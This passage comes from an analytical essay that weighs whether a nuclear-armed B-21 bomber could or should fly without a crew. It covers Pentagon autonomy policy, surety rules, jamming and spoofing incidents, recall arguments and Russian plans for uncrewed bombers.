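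The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Planners would presumably choose a nuclear bomber's targets before take-off, so a B-21 that flew itself to a chosen target with nobody aboard might count as semi-autonomous, and might avoid the senior review that the Pentagon requires for many autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 edition of the directive has no "human in the loop" requirement.

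The 2023 edition may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, but no news reports of a new edition had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

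The same memorandum cancelled the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its "associated guidance". That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of the loop in the president's nuclear decisions. The public text of the new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though Trump also ordered a classified annex. Section 1638 is unaffected, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

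### Two-person control

Air Force nuclear surety rules, which are meant to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control, deal mainly with handling the weapons. Under the best-known rule, two-person control, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two authorised people present must be able to recognise a mistake or an unauthorised act by the other.

A B-21 with two pilots fits the principle of two-person control, as would Bussiere's pilot and weapon systems officer. But the principle cannot require two people aboard every nuclear-armed aircraft in flight, because the Department of Defense's 2022 review lists the single-seat F-35A fighter as a carrier of the B61-12.

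The B-21's own safety rules could still require a crew. The Pentagon approves specific rules for each nuclear weapon system before it enters service. Because the B-21's standard crew is two pilots, its rules will probably be written for an aircraft with pilots aboard. The Air Force would then have to get those rules rewritten before it could fly a nuclear-armed B-21 with nobody aboard.

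## Are the reasons for keeping a crew on nuclear missions sound?

No public rule requires people aboard, so the case for a nuclear crew depends on the reasons given for it. Air Force officials have seldom explained their reasons in more than a sentence or two. Analysts outside the service have argued at greater length, and most of them agree with the officials. Their reasons are stronger against remote piloting than against autonomous flight. A further difficulty is that the United States already relies on missiles with nobody aboard to deliver nuclear warheads.

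### Losing control of the aircraft

In 2014 the unnamed defence official discussed what might happen if an uncrewed aircraft received false instructions. Atherton wrote in Popular Science that an enemy who jams the link to a Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, deprives its owner of some intelligence, but the loss of a nuclear-armed bomber "would mean something much worse". Atherton also cited the RQ-170, a stealth drone that came down in Iran in early December 2011. Iranian television showed it almost intact a few days later.

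An unnamed Iranian engineer gave Iran's version in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. According to the engineer, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. They then fed it false GPS signals, a technique called spoofing, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer said that a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two sites damaged the drone's underside when it landed.

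Much of this is disputed. A senior US official told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". Other American officials blamed a malfunction, though they could not explain how Iran got the drone intact. Todd Humphreys, whose university laboratory has spoofed a drone, found the claim not credible because the RQ-170 probably had access to encrypted military GPS, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*.

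David Cenciotti raised other doubts in The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011). He wrote that a drone that loses its link is supposed to circle until the link returns or the fuel runs out, not land by itself. He also thought it unlikely that such a valuable aircraft navigated by GPS alone, since even some guided bombs carry inertial systems, which track movement without outside signals. He guessed that jamming cut the link and the drone circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed.

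The argument about crews depends only partly on which account is right, because in every version a secret aircraft came down in hostile territory with nobody aboard to take over. But the case can't support the stronger claim that an enemy could steer a nuclear bomber to a runway of its choosing. Only the Iranian engineer's account includes that kind of control, and that account has the most against it.

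Russia lost a much larger drone, an S-70 combat aircraft weighing more than 20 tonnes, over eastern Ukraine in October 2024. According to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, analysts thought the Russians had probably lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and a Russian fighter apparently shot it down to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. A B-21 deep inside enemy airspace might have no friendly fighter nearby to do the same.

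Jamming is a good argument against remote piloting but a weaker one against a B-21 that flies itself, because it could operate without a communications link. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote that removing the link would block only some kinds of hacking. A hacker could still reach the aircraft on the ground or plant malicious code through its maintenance software. A person aboard could disable a compromised system or physically disconnect it. They also noted that nobody can recall the aircraft without a link.

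The ability to recall a bomber is a weaker reason for keeping a crew than it seems, because headquarters can recall a crewed bomber only if the pilots receive the message. During the Cold War, Strategic Air Command had its bombers turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue, and software could follow the same rule.

A crew provides some separation between the radio and the flight controls. Pilots can read a message, check its code and decide not to believe it. On an uncrewed aircraft, the message has to reach the software that flies the plane, which a hacker could try to attack through the radio link. Engineers could reduce that danger with a receiver that accepts only a short coded instruction to turn back. A successful forgery would then send the bomber home, which would ruin the mission but wouldn't start a war.

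Velez-Green, a defence analyst, had already made the case for crews in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in August 2016. He wrote in CNAS's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016) that many things can and should be automated, but nuclear bombers are "not one of them". *A Stable Nuclear Future?* cites his article for its worst outcome, in which an armed aircraft goes out of control because of a malfunction or unforeseen condition and nuclear powers begin to escalate. In a less severe case, a country could lose a nuclear weapon and face a diplomatic crisis. Velez-Green co-wrote that later paper, too, so the two are not independent opinions.

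### What a crew can notice and decide

Schwartz and Chilton wanted a person in the cockpit above all for releasing a nuclear weapon. Heinrichs, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, sees a practical benefit in having pilots on a bomber because they can adapt and change targets during a mission, which helps against moving targets.

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm false. Horowitz and his co-authors use the incident to show how people draw on context that automated systems lack. But Petrov was at a ground station. His example supports keeping people involved in the decision, and a remote operator could fill that role as well as a pilot could.

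A crew in flight has less to decide than Petrov had, because it acts only on the president's order. Pilots can check that an order is genuine, notice a faulty weapon or a navigation error, and report problems, but they aren't there to reconsider the president's decision. The Air Force does not publish its crews' nuclear procedures, so outsiders can't say exactly when a crew may abort.

One could argue that a crew's ability to refuse an order is a safeguard, whatever the procedures say. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* gives this some support by suggesting that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people control them. That would be worth doing only if ordinary crews can obstruct those in command. But a crew that might refuse an unlawful order might also refuse a lawful one. The Air Force officials who favour crews have not publicly cited the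 ability to refuse orders as a reason for keeping them.

A crew can also fail to notice mistakes. In August 2007 a bomber mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The Air Force lost track of the weapons for 36 hours, according to Kristensen's *The Minot Investigations*. The first error was made on the ground, and an uncrewed bomber would have carried the wrong missiles too, but having people aboard did not prevent the flight.

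Software has improved a good deal since critics first complained that it couldn't adapt. In December 2019 Horowitz and his co-authors judged that machine learning was not mature enough to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control, partly because false data could fool it. Older rule-based software did badly in situations its designers had not foreseen. In November 2025 The War Zone pointed to Hivemind, an autonomy package that Shield AI had already put on a range of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and to another company's work on automating an Air Force tanker.

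These systems show that software can handle more of the flying, including some of the replanning that Heinrichs credits to pilots. They are not evidence that software can judge whether a nuclear strike still makes sense, but the crew isn't responsible for making that judgment either.

### Bringing live weapons home

The 2014 official's remark that aircraft with pilots aboard land where the pilots want them to was about reliability. The Air Force expressed a related doubt in *RPA Vector*, its February 2014 long-term plan for remotely piloted aircraft. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* quotes the plan as saying that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that even with safeguards the service might not consider it for uncrewed aircraft.

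This statement is closer to an institutional view than Rand's remark two years later because it appears in a headquarters document. It is still a forecast, and each half is qualified with "may". The planners treated the obstacle as partly technical, so better safeguards could remove some of it.

A crew doesn't guarantee a safe return. Crewed B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, scattering radioactive material both times. In 2008 a B-2 crashed on take-off from Guam after moisture in its sensors gave the flight computers false readings, and the two pilots could only eject. Pilots help most with failures that leave the aircraft flyable, when someone has to decide whether to go on, turn back or land elsewhere.

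The official's point about landing has weakened the most since it was made. According to The War Zone, fully autonomous emergency landing was reliable by late 2025 and available on some commercial aircraft. But those systems land aircraft at friendly airports in peacetime, and a damaged bomber returning from a nuclear war might have trouble finding a usable runway, let alone a working satellite signal. The Air Force has not announced any uncrewed B-21 flights, so there is no public safety record for comparing crewed and uncrewed flights of the bomber.

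### Missiles have no crews either

Gen. James Cartwright, who led Strategic Command before Chilton and then became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the main objection. *America's Next Stealth Bomber* (Hasik and Rizzo, 2015) reports his remark that ballistic missiles have no crews, yet the country trusts them to deliver nuclear weapons. In July 2011 he told *Time* magazine that nobody had shown him anything that "required a person in that airplane".

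The Long Range Stand Off missile, one of the B-21's weapons, strengthens his point because it will fly itself to the target after launch. The crew's control will end at launch, and the warhead will travel the last and most dangerous part of the route without the crew. A crew delivering the B61-12 bomb, by contrast, stays with the weapon until close to the target.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* gives the standard reply, which is that a missile does not come back once launched, whereas a government can send an uncrewed bomber on patrol before deciding to attack. Horowitz and his co-authors wrote that leaders who did this would have "effectively delegated the decision to start nuclear war" to communications links and onboard automation. Scharre made a similar point in about 2017, in Discover's *Report Tells Pentagon to Beware Nuclear Drone Bombers*. He said that an uncrewed bomber might circle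 during a crisis, and that its owners would need very trustworthy software and reliable communications to keep control of it.

"Delegated" is too strong a word if the bomb stays locked. An aircraft waiting for an unlocking code has no more authority to start a war than a crew waiting for the same code. But patrolling is still dangerous. A ballistic missile flies for about half an hour, after the president has decided to use it. A bomber on patrol might spend a day in the air with a live weapon before anyone has decided whether to use it, and then have to land with it. That leaves far more time for a fault, a hack or a misunderstanding.

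The reply doesn't cover every mission. An uncrewed B-21 that took off only after the president's order and flew straight to its target would be much like a slow cruise missile, except that its commanders could try to call it back. The remaining worry would be the length of the flight.

Horowitz and his co-authors discuss that problem in connection with Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo designed to travel by itself. At its reported speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. Leaders might try to end the war in that time but be unable to recall the torpedo. A B-21 without a crew would take hours rather than days, but leaders might be unable to recall it either. A crewed bomber could also continue to its target if it never received its recall order.

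Sending out bombers only after a decision to attack would give up much of what makes them different from missiles. RUSI's *The US Long Range Strike Bomber* quotes the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review on the value of bombers that the United States can visibly deploy in a crisis. Hasik and Rizzo doubted how seriously other countries take such displays. If the Air Force does want armed bombers that can wait and turn back, a crew is most useful on those missions. Cartwright's comparison with missiles fails for them but is stronger for a direct strike. The United States stopped routinely keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air in 1968, so the difference would matter mainly in a crisis.

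### An argument for an uncrewed nuclear bomber

Scharre told Discover that nobody in the American defence community seemed to be promoting nuclear drone bombers, an idea the community considered "crazy". Eight years earlier, Adam Lowther, a research professor at the Air Force Research Institute in Alabama, had proposed one in *Unmanned and nuclear* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009), stressing that the views were his own.

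Lowther wanted the Air Force to replace its nuclear bombers with a stealthy uncrewed aircraft based on the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone. It would carry two B61 bombs and cost about $150 million, compared with more than $1 billion for the bomber the Air Force was then planning. Because it would be less than half the size of a B-52 and need less runway, the Air Force could spread it among more bases in a crisis. It could fly through radiation that might kill a pilot. Lowther also argued that, unlike a ballistic missile, it could loiter, follow a moving target and turn back before releasing its weapons.

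He said the objections, including the belief among aviators that a crew brings more accountability and "moral certainty", had some merit but were not insurmountable. He answered the fear that terrorists might get a nuclear weapon from a crash by saying that a proposed new warhead would be safer, but the United States never built it.

The biggest weakness in his case is that he did not discuss jamming. Recall and retargeting from the ground, and supervision by a person "on the loop", all need a communications link that jamming could cut. His cost argument doesn't apply to the B-21, because he was comparing a small new drone with a large new bomber. The B-21 already has a cockpit, so leaving it empty doesn't lower the purchase price.

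Endurance is a better reason to remove the crew. Horowitz and his co-authors noted in 2019 that B-2 crews had flown for at most 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80 and might stay up for several days with refuelling. They also mentioned a 64-day record for a refuelled aircraft, but that was a Cessna with a crew of two. Bombers that could stay airborne longer would be harder to destroy in a surprise attack and would give leaders more time to decide. But these benefits come from patrolling with live weapons, and the case against uncrewed bombers is strongest for that use.

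### Uncrewed flight for other missions

Most writers who see some use in an uncrewed B-21 have conventional missions in mind. Justin Bronk and Timothy Stafford of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, took this division between conventional and nuclear missions for granted in an article for the institute in late 2015, writing that the bomber "must be a manned aircraft" because of its nuclear role. They did not argue for this, so their article is evidence that the idea was widely accepted but gives it little support.

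Bronk and Stafford argued against optional manning altogether. Uncrewed conventional missions could last longer, but they would need either a satellite link that an enemy could detect and interrupt, or complicated software that raised ethical questions about releasing weapons. An aircraft designed to fly only without a crew saves the weight and space of a cockpit and life support, but the new bomber would still need both for its nuclear missions. Bronk and Stafford concluded that it would combine the disadvantages of crewed and uncrewed designs "without the benefits of either". Their criticism of the design is fair, but the Air Force has now paid for the cockpit, and the remaining question is whether uncrewed flight would be worth its extra cost.

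The War Zone argued in 2017 that an uncrewed B-21 would be useful, mainly for surveillance and communications. It could loiter at high altitude inside defended airspace, gather intelligence and pass data between other stealth aircraft. The article listed these uncrewed tasks alongside the bomber's "manned strike role and nuclear attack roles". In its 2025 article on the one-pilot memo, The War Zone added that with an uncrewed bomber, the Air Force would not have to rescue a crew shot down where even a B-21 could not survive, and could move aircraft between bases without taking up crews' time. It also warned that sending out such a valuable and secret aircraft with nobody aboard would be risky. Rescuing a crew would be at least as hard on a nuclear mission, but neither article proposed flying nuclear missions uncrewed.

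More recent commentary has not gone much further. A writer in the National Security Journal, encouraged by the B-2 strikes on Iran in 2025, called an uncrewed option for the B-21 "worth looking into" against Russian and Chinese air defences. *Magazine, Not Platform* (2026), a post on a personal blog in May, proposed a crewed aircraft directing several large uncrewed ones loaded with cruise missiles. It claimed that this would solve the problems of nuclear surety, cost and industrial capacity, but the post is short and offers little support for such large claims. The arrangement would put the controllers closer to the missile carriers than a ground station could be, but it would still depend on a link between aircraft.

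### Russia's plans for an uncrewed bomber

Velez-Green doubted that Russia shared his view that nuclear bombers need crews. His CNAS paper based this on two reports. In July 2016, unnamed officials told the Russian outlet *Pravda* that a planned hypersonic bomber, able to strike from space, would have an uncrewed variant, though Velez-Green acknowledged that nobody had confirmed this. In 2012, Lt. Gen. Anatoly Zhikharev, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, had said only that the country was considering a "pilotless" nuclear bomber.

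The idea came up again in Russia in December 2019, when Lt. Gen. Sergey Kobylash said that the country would have a new, uncrewed strategic bomber by 2040, according to C4ISRNET. He did not explicitly say that it would carry nuclear weapons, but it would replace a bomber that does. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on the Russian military, noted at the time that Russia did not yet have a strike drone in service. He expected Russia's next bomber, the PAK DA, in about 2027 and thought it was an open question whether that aircraft would be uncrewed.

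Little has come of these plans so far. 19FortyFive (2026) judged the PAK DA to be about as close to leaving the design stage as it had been six years earlier, and the S-70 that Russia lost over Ukraine was the kind of large combat drone that such plans would have to build on. The Russian statements show that senior officers in another nuclear power find the idea acceptable, but they are not evidence that anyone can do it safely.

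Other countries might have stronger motives for arming drones with nuclear weapons. Scharre named North Korea, Pakistan and India as states whose forces are more vulnerable than America's, and he thought such drones might have advantages for a country that could not build a bomber able to survive modern air defences. The United States has less reason to take the risk because it is about to have a bomber of that kind, with seats for two pilots.
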